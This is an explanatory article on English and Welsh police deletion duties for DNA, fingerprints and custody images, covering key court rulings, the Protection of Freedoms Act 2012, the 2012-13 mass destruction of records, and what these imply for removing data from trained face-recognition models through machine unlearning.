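# Legal deletion duties for biometric records as a guide to machine unlearning requirements

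## What police biometric records are and how a model learns from them

Police biometric records are the samples, measurements and photographs of a person's body that police keep to identify that person again. Officers in England and Wales routinely take a DNA sample, fingerprints and a photograph when they arrest someone, and a laboratory derives a DNA profile from the sample. Courts and Parliament have told police to destroy many of these records when no conviction follows.

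That duty is clear while the record is a file in a database. It is harder to interpret once somebody has used the file to train a machine learning model, such as one that compares faces, because deleting the file does not change the model. What would police or a software supplier have to prove to show that they had met the duty? Could current methods of machine unlearning, which aim to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model, provide that proof? England and Wales are a good place to study these questions because Parliament wrote detailed retention rules for them and public bodies have published figures on deletion for more than a decade. Scotland and Northern Ireland share the national databases but have their own rules.

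### The records

The Forensic Information Databases (FIND) Strategy Board oversees the national DNA and fingerprint collections, and its *Supplementary content*, a companion to its annual report, gives the official definitions for both. A DNA sample is physical material, usually cells swabbed from the inner cheek, that contains the person's entire genome. The laboratory examines 16 small areas of that genome and a sex marker, and records a pair of numbers for each area. The resulting list is the DNA profile. The board's example starts with X,Y for a man, followed by 14,19, 9.3,9.3 and 12,15. Two unrelated people have less than a one in a billion chance of sharing a full profile.

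Retesting a DNA sample could reveal information about a person's health or ancestry. A DNA profile is useful for little except matching, but because children inherit half of their profile from each parent, police can also use it to search for a suspect's close relatives.

A fingerprint record contains rolled impressions of every fingertip, flat impressions of the fingers and thumbs, and prints of both palms. Officers mostly capture these on an electronic scanner in the custody suite. Because prints load quickly, police use them to confirm who the person is before filing the DNA profile and the arrest under that name.

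A custody image is the photograph police take after an arrest. People can recognise someone from it by eye, and it is easy to copy between systems.

### The databases

The National DNA Database, set up in 1995, stores profiles from people and from crime scenes. IDENT1 stores fingerprints. Both refer to arrest histories held on the Police National Computer, and staff of the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, reconcile the DNA records against it, according to the Home Office's *Forensic Information Databases Service*. If an officer bags two people's swabs with each other's forms, each profile is filed under the wrong name, and an instruction to delete one person's record would remove the other's. Integrity checks in 2024/25 found 212 sample or record handling errors by police forces, a category that includes such mix-ups, compared with 335,933 newly loaded profiles, according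 to the FIND Strategy Board's *Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board Annual Report* (2025).

The Police National Database is a different system from the Police National Computer. The government created it after an inquiry into the 2002 murder of two schoolgirls in Soham found that the country needed a shared view of intelligence held by local forces. It went live in 2011, draws on all 43 forces in England and Wales and on others across the United Kingdom, and holds the custody images that police search by face. There are about 19 million of these images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the search software. The most recent DNA count in the table comes from a minister's parliamentary answer, Jones (2026), in *Biometrics*. Jones calls the records "subject samples", but they are profiles.

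| Database | Records | People | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National DNA Database | 7,490,730 profiles from individuals | about 6,210,328 | 30 September 2025 | Jones |
| IDENT1 | 28,995,971 fingerprint forms | 8,875,582 | 31 March 2025 | FIND Strategy Board |
| Police National Database | about 19 million custody images | no count given | December 2025 | Home Office |

Police fingerprint a person again at each new arrest, which is why IDENT1 holds more than three forms for every individual. The custody image total is also the number of images, not people. It is less certain than the other two totals because the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) gives a different figure, "over 16.5 million facial records", in a 2026 briefing. The two bodies may be counting different things, and neither explains the gap.

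About 91% of the profiles on the DNA database in March 2025 came from forces in England and Wales, and only those fall under the deletion rules of the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Control differs between the collections. The FIND Strategy Board counted 32 vetted staff with access to the DNA database, which police officers cannot open directly. Forces own the fingerprint records they upload to IDENT1, but the Home Office deletes them on the forces' behalf. Each force first stores custody images in its own systems, and further copies exist elsewhere.

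### How a face search works

Suppose a shop's camera films a thief. An investigator submits a still from the footage, called the probe image, to the Police National Database. This is called retrospective facial recognition. Police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 such searches a month, using software from the company Cognitec.

The software first finds the face in the still. A model then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that might run to several hundred entries. The software holds a template for each custody image too, and the whole collection that it searches is the gallery. It compares the probe's template with each one in the gallery and computes a similarity score for every pair. Suppliers do not all use the same formula, but a common one treats the two templates as arrows a and b and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

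s(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Arrows that point almost the same way score close to 1. The software discards pairs that score below a threshold and lists the rest from most to least similar. A lower threshold misses fewer true matches but returns more false ones. One chief constable sets this threshold for all forces, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

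A trained operator compares the listed faces with the probe by eye and passes any match to the investigating officer, who must treat it as intelligence rather than evidence and look for other evidence before acting. Inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know this rule, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on a match, according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's account of the Guardian's coverage.

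In the National Physical Laboratory's test for the Home Office, the Cognitec software returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the gallery. It also wrongly listed people from some demographic groups more often than others. POST reports a higher rate of false positives for Black and Asian faces, and links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. Anyone whose photograph is in the gallery therefore faces a small risk of being misidentified in every search, whether or not they have ever committed an offence.

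Police are due to change the software soon. The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from IDEMIA for a new national service, and in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) it promises forces a newly tested algorithm from 2027.

### How the model was trained

DNA matching needs no training, since the database simply compares pairs of numbers. A face model has to acquire its method from examples. The supplier gathers a training set, typically a very large number of photographs with several of each person and a label showing which belong together. The model starts with arbitrary values for its parameters, the millions of numbers that determine how it turns a picture into a template. Training then repeats one cycle many times over. The model computes templates for a small batch of photographs, and a formula called the loss measures how far it has placed pictures of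 the same person apart and pictures of different people together. For each photograph, calculus gives the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest. The program averages these gradients over the batch and takes a small step the opposite way, which lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ_old − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_m) / m

In this expression θ stands for all the parameters, g₁ to g_m are the gradients from the m photographs in the batch, and η sets the size of the step. In a batch of 512, one photograph supplies 1/512 of the average. Its effect is tiny but reaches practically every parameter. It also affects later steps, because the program computes the next batch's gradients at the parameter values that this step has altered. A supplier who had recorded one photograph's contribution could subtract it, but the changes it caused in all the later steps would remain.

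When training ends, the supplier freezes the parameters and ships them without the photographs. The model can now make a template for any face, including faces outside the training set. A good template of someone is therefore no sign that the supplier trained the model on that person.

The gallery and the training set are separate collections with different owners and uses, and a photograph can be in either, both or neither. An arrestee's photograph is ordinarily in the gallery only. A photograph that a supplier obtained abroad, of someone who has never had contact with the British police, may be in the training set only. A custody image would be in both if police or the Home Office gave it to a supplier for training. When a live police camera scans a passer-by and finds no match, the system deletes the image at once, so it ends up in neither. One person can also be in both collections through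 two different photographs, and deleting the custody image then leaves the other photograph in the training set.

The systems British police search with are better documented than the data suppliers trained them on. The Home Office's summary of the Cognitec test does not describe the training photographs. POST notes that a lack of diversity in training data can produce racial bias in the finished system. It also mentions a suggestion that training on low-quality pictures could help with old custody images and poor camera footage, which gives police and suppliers a practical reason to want real images of this kind.

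### One arrest, followed through

Owen Tarrant, an invented example, is 24 and has no previous convictions. In March 2026 police arrest him on suspicion of stealing a coat from a shop, take his DNA, fingerprints and photograph, and release him without charge because the shop's footage shows somebody else. They search the national databases once for his DNA profile and fingerprints and find no match. Shop theft is a minor offence under the retention rules, so police must then delete both. The photograph comes under looser rules, which leave police "more space for discretion", in the words of the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025).

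The original photograph is stored in the arresting force's custody system, and the force sends a copy to the Police National Database. Forces across the United Kingdom do this for everyone they arrest, according to *Poor quality custody photos could lead to crimes not being detected* (Jacques, 2025). Some forces also run their own face search system, and if Tarrant's does, it may hold another copy. The FIND Strategy Board has also planned a new collection of custody images on the platform that stores fingerprints, with the ability to automate deletion.

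Each system that searches faces computes a template from its copy of a photograph. If the software stores templates in a separate index, deleting the photograph removes the template only if the software links the two. Templates from different models are not comparable, so the move from Cognitec to IDEMIA means computing new ones from the stored photographs. Any photograph that police should already have deleted would also get a new template.

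Backups hold older copies of all this. If a technician restores one after a fault, Tarrant's photograph comes back unless somebody repeats the deletion.

His picture might also enter a test set, a collection used to measure how well an algorithm performs. The Home Office chose IDEMIA's algorithm partly for its results in such a test environment. Test photographs do not change the parameters, but the scores can influence which product police buy and where they set the threshold.

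The last place is the model itself. Suppose a supplier receives a batch of custody images that includes Tarrant's and trains the next version of the model on it. His photograph then alters the model's parameters, which the supplier installs wherever it sells the software. Ordinary deletion can remove every earlier copy, provided somebody knows where each one is. It cannot remove the photograph's effect on the parameters, because they contain no file with his name on it.

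### The terms for removing a record from a model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training examples, called the forget set, no longer influence it. Here the forget set is a single photograph, but a change in the law could expand it to millions. The surest method is to remove the forget set from the training data and train again from the beginning. Researchers call the result the retrained model, and they judge methods that need less computation by how closely their results match it.

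Membership inference is a test that estimates whether a given example was in a model's training set. To test a face model, someone might feed in two photographs of Tarrant and check whether their templates lie closer together than those of pairs from similar people known not to be in the training data. The test gives only a likelihood, and a low score is ambiguous because the supplier may have removed the photograph's influence, or the photograph may have stayed in the training set and left a trace too faint for the test to detect.

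## What courts and statutes required police to delete

A deletion duty is a legal obligation to destroy a record when a stated condition is met. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) once contained a simple one. If police took fingerprints or a DNA sample from a suspect who was later acquitted, they had to destroy the material "as soon as practicable after the conclusion of the proceedings". According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the duty covered the sample but not the DNA profile a laboratory derived from it. The law only barred police from using the profile.

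Breaking the duty had few consequences. In 1999 DNA from a rape matched a man whose sample police should already have destroyed, and he pleaded guilty. In another case the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that a trial judge could still admit evidence obtained through an unlawfully kept sample. Two cases caused public disquiet because prosecutors could not use strong DNA evidence of a rape and a murder. The matches had come after each suspect's earlier case ended without a conviction. In 2001 Parliament replaced the duty with a power to keep the fingerprints and DNA of anyone suspected of a recordable offence, broadly one that can lead to prison, whatever the outcome. Guidelines from the Association of Chief Police Officers (ACPO) told forces to delete only in exceptional cases.

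### S. and Marper, 2008

In January 2001, police in Sheffield arrested an 11-year-old boy, S., on suspicion of attempted robbery. Two months later they arrested Michael Marper on suspicion of harassing his partner. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper after the couple reconciled. Both asked the police to destroy their fingerprints and DNA. The police refused, and the British courts upheld the refusals at every level. The two then complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life. A state may interfere with it only if the law permits the interference, it serves a recognised purpose such as preventing crime, and it is proportionate to that purpose.

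The government argued that keeping a record did no harm unless it later matched a crime scene, and that the matches were valuable. It counted 181,000 profiles that the old law would have destroyed. Police had linked 8,251 of them, about one in 22, to crime-scene stains from 13,079 offences, including 109 murders.

In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights did not find these figures decisive because they did not show how many links had led to convictions, or how many convictions had depended on keeping the records of unconvicted people. In most of the individual cases that the government described, the suspect's DNA had matched a stain already on the database. Police could have found those matches with one search soon after the arrest, without keeping anyone's profile indefinitely.

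The judges found unanimously that the United Kingdom had violated article 8. They objected above all to the "blanket and indiscriminate" nature of the power, which took no account of the offence or the suspect's age and had no time limit or independent review. They also rejected the argument that an unused record is harmless, because storing personal data is itself an interference with private life. They added that unconvicted people had reason to feel the state was treating them as guilty. By contrast, police had to destroy volunteers' samples on request, even though those samples would have been just as useful for enlarging the database.

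The court recognised that keeping DNA samples is more intrusive than keeping profiles or fingerprints, but the retention power was so broad that these differences did not change the result.

S. and Marper each claimed £5,000 for distress, but the court awarded only legal costs. It left the United Kingdom to choose a remedy, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, a body of European governments that monitors compliance with judgments. Police destroyed the two applicants' material in December 2008, the month of the judgment, according to the United Kingdom Government's *The Gaughran group of cases* (2024), a report to that committee, but everyone else in their position had to wait for legislation.

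### The wait for a statute

The wait lasted almost five years. The government removed children under 10 from the database and consulted on reform. Parliament passed a first replacement law, but the government that took office in May 2010 did not bring it into force. Police kept applying the ACPO guidelines.

Two more men challenged the guidelines. Police had arrested GC in 2007 on suspicion of assaulting his girlfriend and released him without charge. They had arrested C in 2009 for rape, among other allegations, and a court acquitted him after the prosecution offered no evidence. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, which had replaced the House of Lords, both sides agreed that keeping the men's data indefinitely breached article 8, but they disagreed about what the court should do. Five of the seven judges reasoned that Parliament had written "may" rather than "must", so the police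 had a choice and the guidelines were at fault. Lords Rodger and Brown dissented because they thought Parliament had intended police to keep everything, which left the police no real choice and made their conduct lawful.

In *R (GC) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2011), a majority of the UK Supreme Court declared the guidelines unlawful but granted no other relief, according to the case summary. It did not order police to destroy even the two men's data. A bill already before Parliament might have allowed police to keep some of the records. If Parliament took too long, the men could go back to court.

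In November 2012, after the bill had become law but before it was in force, the High Court reached the same conclusion in *R (V) v Commissioner of the City of London Police*. According to a note on the case by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal defence solicitors, the judges wanted a consistent national approach, so police should not start deleting early and courts should not order destruction one case at a time. Police therefore continued to hold records under guidelines that the Supreme Court had already declared unlawful.

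### The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012

The *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* received Royal Assent on 1 May 2012, and its main deletion rules took effect on 31 October 2013. It inserted new sections into PACE, starting with 63D. Section 63D reverses the 2001 default by requiring police to destroy fingerprints and DNA profiles unless another section allows police to keep them. Police must also destroy material they took unlawfully, or after an arrest that was unlawful or based on mistaken identity.

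How long police may keep a DNA profile and fingerprints depends on the offence and the outcome. A "qualifying offence" is one on a list of more serious crimes, mainly violent offences, sexual offences and burglary.

| Person | Retention of DNA profile and fingerprints |
|---|---|
| Arrested for or charged with a minor offence, not convicted | until the case ends |
| Given a penalty notice for disorder | 2 years |
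| Arrested for a qualifying offence, not charged | 3 years, but only if the Biometrics Commissioner consents |
| Charged with a qualifying offence, not convicted | 3 years |
| Convicted once of a minor offence while under 18 | 5 years, plus the length of any custodial sentence |
| Convicted as an adult of a recordable offence | indefinitely |

The periods for unconvicted people generally don't apply to someone with a previous conviction for a recordable offence, so police can keep that person's new material indefinitely too. The Act also allows police to run one "speculative search", comparing the new profile and fingerprints with the national databases before destroying them. Police can therefore still find the kind of match that the government had relied on most in Strasbourg.

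Owen Tarrant, the invented shop-theft suspect, falls in the first row. If police had arrested him for burglary and released him without charge, they could have applied under section 63G to the Biometrics Commissioner, an independent official, to keep his material. Police can apply if the alleged victim was under 18, vulnerable or personally connected to the suspect, or if the chief officer believes that keeping the material is necessary to prevent or detect crime. The suspect can make representations before the Commissioner decides. At the end of three years, police can ask a court for two more, whether or not they had charged the person.

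Parliament later amended the law so that police no longer need the Commissioner's consent to keep a person's material for three years if that person was arrested for, but not charged with, a terrorism-related qualifying offence. Better Regulation's *Retention of Biometric Data for Counter-Terrorism Purposes etc* reproduces the amendment.

A chief officer can override the normal deadlines by making a written national security determination about a named person, which allows police to keep that person's material for up to five years. The Commissioner reviews every determination and can require police to destroy the material if keeping it is not necessary and proportionate.

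Section 63R sets a stricter rule for DNA samples. Police must destroy a sample as soon as the laboratory has derived a profile from it, and no later than six months after taking it. This applies to convicted people as well as those released without charge. The government told the Committee of Ministers that the rule went further than the Strasbourg judgment required. The rule is meant to prevent anyone from later extracting new genetic information from stored cells. Six months gives the laboratory time for its analysis, according to the Home Office's *DNA and Fingerprint Provisions* (2019). If a court needs the sample as evidence, police may keep it until the proceedings end. Section 63U more broadly suspends the destruction rules while police or prosecutors may have to disclose material to the defence.

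### Copies of a record

A duty to destroy a record must specify whether it covers copies. Section 63Q of PACE, which was inserted by the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* and came fully into force on 31 January 2014, sets different rules for fingerprints and DNA profiles. When police must destroy fingerprints, they must also destroy any copies they hold. When they must destroy a DNA profile, they may keep a copy only "in a form which does not include information which identifies the person". The text of both Acts is on the government's legislation site.

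Police may therefore lawfully keep a copy of a DNA profile but not a copy of a fingerprint. The section does not define identifying information, which has at least two possible meanings. On a narrow reading, it covers a name, date of birth, or barcode that leads back to the arrest record, so police could keep a laboratory file containing Tarrant's 16 pairs of numbers if they removed those labels. On a broad reading, the numbers themselves identify him, because almost nobody else shares them and police could link the file to him if they ever took another sample. The narrow reading is more plausible as a matter of drafting, because every copy of a profile includes at least some of the numbers and the broad reading would leave the exception almost nothing to permit. But the narrow reading gives weaker protection, because it relies on nobody comparing the file with a new sample.

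Section 63Q also applies only to the police. Its wording does not clearly cover a copy that a private laboratory or software supplier keeps for its own purposes, and it does not mention things computed from a record that are not copies of it.

### Custody images and the ruling of 2012

Parliament left custody images out of the new rules. The Act was written in response to the Strasbourg case, which was about fingerprints and DNA. Photographs were covered separately by section 64A of PACE, which allows police to photograph anyone they detain and keep the image for purposes connected with crime. GC had raised the question of his photograph in the Supreme Court, but the judges gave no opinion because the lower court had not properly considered it. The first ruling in England on custody images came on 22 June 2012, seven weeks after the Act became law.

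The claimants were a woman known as RMC and a boy known as FJ. Police arrested RMC in 2007 on suspicion of assaulting a community support officer who had stopped her cycling on the pavement. They arrested FJ in 2009, when he was 12, on suspicion of raping his second cousin. Prosecutors decided not to charge RMC, and police took no further action against FJ. Both asked the Metropolitan Police to destroy their records. RMC's solicitors wrote in September 2009, but the force overlooked the letter, and a commander did not decide on her photograph until 2 March 2012, two weeks before the hearing.

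The force said it followed national guidance on police information. Under that guidance, police kept every record for at least six years if it was accurate and still useful. RMC's record would be reviewed after ten years. FJ's could be kept until he turned 100, with a review every ten years.

Lord Justice Richards gave the main judgment in the High Court case *R (RMC and FJ) v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (2012). He concluded that older Strasbourg decisions, which had held that police photographs did not engage article 8, no longer applied because the court in S. and Marper had treated fingerprints as comparable to photographs. He accepted that fixed rules are legitimate and that the police guidance on keeping photographs was more structured than the regime condemned in 2008. But the guidance did not distinguish adequately between convicted and unconvicted people, set long retention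 periods, and took too little account of a suspect's age. The commander's reasons added to the concern about stigma, because he had justified keeping the photographs partly on the ground that each allegation was still recorded as a crime and each claimant was the only suspect.

The judges declared the policy unlawful. They did not order police to destroy the two photographs, because a revised policy might justify keeping them. They allowed the force a "reasonable further period", "to be measured in months, not years", to rewrite its policy, but set no date. The government published its national review of custody images in February 2017, more than four and a half years after the judgment.

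FJ also asked police to delete the entry about his arrest from the Police National Computer. The court refused, because an incomplete history could mislead officers if somebody made a similar allegation. A person can therefore win a ruling against the retention of a photograph and still have a police record of the arrest that produced it.

Courts have been more willing to order destruction when police had no right to take the photograph. In 2013 the High Court held that police must destroy images of a woman they had refused to release from a cordon until she let them photograph her.

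### People with convictions

The 2008 judgment protected only people who had not been convicted. Police in Northern Ireland caught Fergus Gaughran driving over the alcohol limit in October 2008. He pleaded guilty, and the court fined him £50 and banned him from driving for a year. Police destroyed his DNA sample in 2015 but intended to keep his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him by a majority that year.

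The Strasbourg judges unanimously found a violation in 2020. They held that a state claiming the power to keep records indefinitely must offset it with effective safeguards, but not that indefinite retention is always unlawful. Northern Ireland kept records without considering the seriousness of the offence or whether police still needed the data, and a convicted person had almost no chance of obtaining a review. The judges compared the case with two earlier ones. Germany's rules had survived a challenge, partly because its police had to check at least every ten years whether they still needed the data. France had lost a case in which a man convicted of a minor offence faced a 40-year retention limit and had no way to request deletion.

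The government argued that more data prevents more crime. The judges replied that this would justify keeping records of the entire population and their dead relatives. They singled out DNA profiles because police can use them to search for family members after the person has died. A retention limit linked to the person's death therefore protects relatives more than indefinite retention does.

The Supreme Court had assumed that Gaughran's photograph was stored on a local database without face search. By 2020 the government accepted that police could upload such photographs to the Police National Database and search them there. The European Court of Human Rights treated this as a reason to examine the case afresh. New search tools can therefore make an earlier assessment of how intrusive a stored photograph is out of date, even if the file is unchanged.

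Police later deleted Gaughran's profile, fingerprints and photograph from local and national databases. The government promised that other convicted people in England and Wales could request a review, in which police would weigh the offence, the time since conviction and the person's conduct. It planned to start these reviews in mid-2025.

European Union law is similar. *ECJ Ruling on Right to Erasure of Biometric and Genetic Data* (Pingen, 2024) describes case C-118/22, in which a Bulgarian man convicted of perjury asked police to remove his data after his legal rehabilitation, and they refused. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that police may not store the biometric and genetic data of everyone convicted of an intentional offence until they die, according to *Right to erasure* (2024). The state must make whoever holds the data check periodically whether storage is still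 necessary, and the person must be able to have the data erased if it is not.

In January 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a Bulgarian rule for systematically collecting biometric data from people under investigation, as Agence Europe reported in *EU law does not allow for systematic collection of sensitive personal data*. The court returned to that rule in *Ministerstvo na vatreshnite raboti* (November 2024) and held that police must themselves assess whether collection is strictly necessary, and cannot leave that to the judge whom they ask to enforce it. These judgments do not bind the United Kingdom, which had left the EU by then, but its Data Protection Act 2018 also requires police to review periodically whether they still need personal data.

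### Automatic deletion and deletion on request

The 2012 Act requires police to delete biometrics after an event such as a decision not to charge, so Tarrant does not have to request it. For custody images, the practical route has been to request deletion, with a presumption in favour of it in some cases. According to Unlock's *DNA retention*, guidance from a charity for people with criminal records, people with no earlier convictions who are charged with a qualifying offence but not convicted can also apply to have their biometrics deleted before the three years are up.

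A right to request deletion helps only people who know about it and persist, and few do in Northern Ireland. Its legislature passed a law modelled on the 2012 Act, but ministers never brought it into force, partly because they feared destroying evidence about killings during the Troubles, the decades of political violence there. Police could therefore keep material from everyone they arrested for a recordable offence. They broadened the grounds for deletion in November 2023 and had received 21 applications by October 2024. They deleted the DNA and fingerprints in nine cases, refused eight applications and had not decided three. In the remaining case, they deleted the material from their own databases but kept it for the commission that investigates Troubles-era deaths.

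Under American federal law, the FBI must promptly remove an arrested person's profile from the national DNA index, but only after the government receives a certified copy of a final court order. The order must show that the charge was dismissed or ended in acquittal, or that prosecutors filed none in time. The profile of an innocent person who never obtains this order can therefore remain in the index.

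The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires deletion without a request, though it applies to private companies and exempts state and local government. A company must publish a retention schedule and permanently destroy a person's biometric identifiers once they have served their purpose, or within three years of the person's last dealings with the company if that comes sooner. People can sue, and a court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The statute covers scans of face geometry but excludes photographs, so a company could have to destroy a face template without having to destroy the photograph it came from.

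Automatic deletion covers people who never ask for it, but it works only if the police force enters the outcome of the case in the database. Otherwise the biometric record is kept, and the person may never find out. A request at least produces a letter and a reply that someone can check later.

### The parts of a deletion duty

These laws can be compared by breaking each duty into seven parts: the trigger (the event that starts the duty), the object (what must be deleted), the copies rule (how far the duty extends beyond the original), the deadline, the exceptions, the overseer who checks compliance, and the sanction for failure. The table lists these parts for the three kinds of record that police take from an unconvicted adult in England and Wales.

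| Part | DNA sample | DNA profile and fingerprints | Custody image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | laboratory derives a profile | case ends, or retention period expires | request or police review |
| Object | physical material | numbers and prints | photograph |
| Copies | no separate rule | all fingerprint copies; profile copies that identify the person | no statutory rule |
| Deadline | six months at most | after one speculative search | none in statute |
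| Exceptions | evidence, disclosure | earlier conviction, qualifying offence, national security, disclosure | continuing police purpose |
| Overseer | Biometrics Commissioner | Biometrics Commissioner; courts for extensions | Information Commissioner |
| Sanction | ban on use | ban on use | data protection enforcement |

The part of a deletion duty that needs the most careful wording is the description of what must be deleted. Before 2001, police could lawfully destroy a sample and keep the profile derived from it, because Parliament had named only the sample, whereas the 2012 Act names both.

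The sanction for late destruction is the weakest part of these rules. Section 63T forbids police to use overdue material in evidence against the person it relates to or to investigate any offence. This resembles the earlier ban, which the House of Lords interpreted as leaving the trial judge free to admit the evidence. The Act sets no fine for missing the deadline, although the Information Commissioner can enforce data protection law against a force. Scotland has gone further by letting its own Biometrics Commissioner serve a compliance notice on police who hold data unlawfully and ask a court to enforce it.

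None of the seven parts requires anyone to prove that the destruction took place. Under an older version of PACE, people entitled to have their fingerprints destroyed could ask to watch, and could demand a certificate, within three months, that police had made the computer data inaccessible. The sections that replaced it in 2013 contain neither right.

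## The destruction of DNA samples and profiles in 2012 and 2013

Before the deletion rules of the 2012 Act could take effect, the Home Office had to remove old material that police would no longer have the right to keep. Between December 2012 and 1 October 2013, laboratories and police forces destroyed 7,753,000 DNA samples, and the Home Office deleted 1,766,000 DNA profiles and 1,672,000 fingerprint records from the national databases. About 480,000 of the profiles had come from children, according to the ministerial statement to Parliament *Protection of Freedoms Act implementation and National DNA Database annual report* (Brokenshire, 2013).

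In *Was this an ending?*, a 2019 history of the database, Skinner and Wienroth rank the destruction in 2012 and 2013 among the largest ever of human samples. They found many official documents about the new rules but very few about how the laboratories carried out the destruction.

### Why it took almost five years

The Strasbourg court gave its judgment in December 2008, but the main deletion rules did not take effect until 31 October 2013, mostly because of politics. In May 2009 the Labour government published a consultation paper that went further than the judgment on one point by proposing to destroy every DNA sample once a laboratory had derived a profile. It conceded much less on profiles. If an adult was arrested but not convicted, police would keep the profile for six years, and in some cases for twelve. Under that plan police could have held Owen Tarrant's profile until 2032.

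Shami Chakrabarti, director of the civil rights group Liberty, said the proposals came "pretty close" to a two-fingered gesture at the court. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, disputed the data behind the retention periods, citing its 2007 report, which had found a lack of evidence that keeping unconvicted people's profiles did much to raise detection rates. Skinner and Wienroth conclude that the government wanted a slow and in some respects minimal response.

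Ministers had also hoped to set the periods by regulation, without a new Act. Two parliamentary committees objected that the subject was too important for that, so the six-year plan went into the Crime and Security Act 2010, which Parliament passed in the last months of the Labour government. Ministers read the Act as giving them six years to clear the existing stock, but they expected to finish by 2012.

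The coalition that took office in May 2010 never brought those provisions into force. It had promised to adopt "the protections of the Scottish model", under which police generally kept DNA only from convicted people and, for a limited period, from some people prosecuted for serious violent or sexual offences. That required another bill, which became law in May 2012. The shadow home secretary, Yvette Cooper, objected that it went too far.

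Technical work took up the remaining eighteen months. Lord Taylor of Holbeach, the minister for criminal information, set out a timetable in a statement that Brokenshire (2012) relayed to the House of Commons on 13 December. Taylor explained that police forces, laboratories and databases all needed preparation. Programmers had to avoid both keeping records unlawfully and deleting records that police could still lawfully use. The timetable mostly held, although fingerprint deletion began two months late, in May 2013. It finished by 1 October.

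### What the government expected it to cost

The Home Office's *Retention of DNA & Fingerprints by Police* (2011), an impact assessment prepared for the bill, estimated that storing a DNA sample in a fridge cost about 90 pence a year and destroying one cost about 3 pence. The destruction estimate came from the Forensic Science Service, the government-owned laboratory that then had 80% of the market and expected to pay about £150,000 to destroy its whole stock in bulk. That price did not include a certificate of destruction for each sample.

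Finding records cost far more than destroying samples. Officials believed about 530,000 DNA profiles were "orphans", meaning the person had no matching entry on the Police National Computer. They assumed one worker could locate 2.4 of these an hour, so the job would need around 140 people for a year at £30,000 each, or about £8 per profile. That is more than 250 times the price of destroying a sample. Paper fingerprints were also expensive because each took an estimated ten minutes.

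| Item | One-off cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying DNA samples | £188,000 | £16,000 |
| Reprogramming the databases | £300,000 | none |
| Tracing and deleting orphaned profiles | £4.2 million | none |
| Destroying paper fingerprints and tracing orphaned ones | £6.0 million | £367,000 |
| Taking new DNA from people arrested again | none | £2.3 million |
| Biometrics Commissioner's office | none | £500,000 |
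| Total, as the Home Office rounded it | £10.8 million | £3.1 million |

The Home Office expected the policy to save £7.3 million a year on refrigeration, for a net saving of £24.1 million over ten years. Most of the refrigeration saving would go to the laboratories rather than police forces, because the laboratories already paid for storage under a new national contract.

Some of these forecasts were close. The Home Office had expected to find 530,000 profiles with no link to the Police National Computer, and it later deleted 504,000. It had expected about 41,000 such fingerprint records but found 373,000, nine times as many. Until it began deleting, it evidently did not know how many fingerprint records in its database it could no longer trace to an arrest. The department planned no later review of the policy and made no arrangements to collect monitoring data for one.

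### Destroying the samples

The Forensic Science Service had closed by the time the work started. Three private companies, LGC, Orchid Cellmark and Key Forensic Services, held most of the samples for the police, and individual forces held some.

Staff first set aside the samples that the law still allowed police to keep. These were mostly less than six months old, and laboratories were still working on them, according to the Home Office's report on the National DNA Database, *NDNAD Annual Report 2012-13* (2013). Staff destroyed all the others, including those of convicted people. Because the rule applied regardless of guilt, nobody had to check a criminal record before destroying a sample. The companies worked in batches at weekends, presumably to avoid disturbing their normal business, and Skinner and Wienroth could discover almost nothing else about the method.

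In May 2013 ministers reported in the Home Office's *Written statement to Parliament* that 6,341,000 DNA samples had been destroyed. About 1.4 million remained to be destroyed before the end of the month, and the department reported that it met the deadline. The final total was well above the figure of about 5.9 million that officials had assumed in 2011. Much of the difference arose because police had continued to take about half a million samples a year.

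### Matching each profile to an arrest record

Profiles took longer because the right to keep one depends on the person's history, which the DNA database does not contain. The Home Office therefore used the Police National Computer to control the process. New software on it found everyone whose profile or fingerprints were on the national DNA or fingerprint database. For each of a person's arrests, it calculated the date until which police could keep the material, and it marked the person's record with the latest date. When that date arrived, it sent a delete message to both databases and noted that officers should take fresh DNA if they arrested the person again.

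The Home Office gave the example of a person arrested three times. Police took no further action after the first arrest, in 2010, so they could not keep the person's biometric records on that basis. In 2011 they charged the person with a serious offence, which allowed them to keep the records for three years, until 2014. In 2013 they issued a penalty notice for disorder, which allowed two years, until 2015. The software used the 2015 date because it was the latest, although the charge allowed a longer period.

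The method failed where the Police National Computer had no entry. Until 2005, police had deleted the computer's records of people who were not convicted but left many of their DNA profiles in place, which removed the information needed to delete those profiles later. The Home Office still dealt with these profiles first, because they were the easiest to identify, and then moved from people with simple histories to people with complicated ones.

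| Group | DNA profiles deleted | Fingerprint records deleted |
|---|---|---|
| No link to the Police National Computer | 504,000 (by February 2013) | 373,000 (August to September 2013) |
| One arrest, no further action | 632,000 (April 2013) | 675,000 (May to June 2013) |
| One arrest, further action, but no power to keep | 204,000 (June 2013) | 188,000 (July 2013) |
| Several arrests, but no power to keep | 426,000 (September 2013) | 436,000 (September to 1 October 2013) |
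| Total | 1,766,000 | 1,672,000 |

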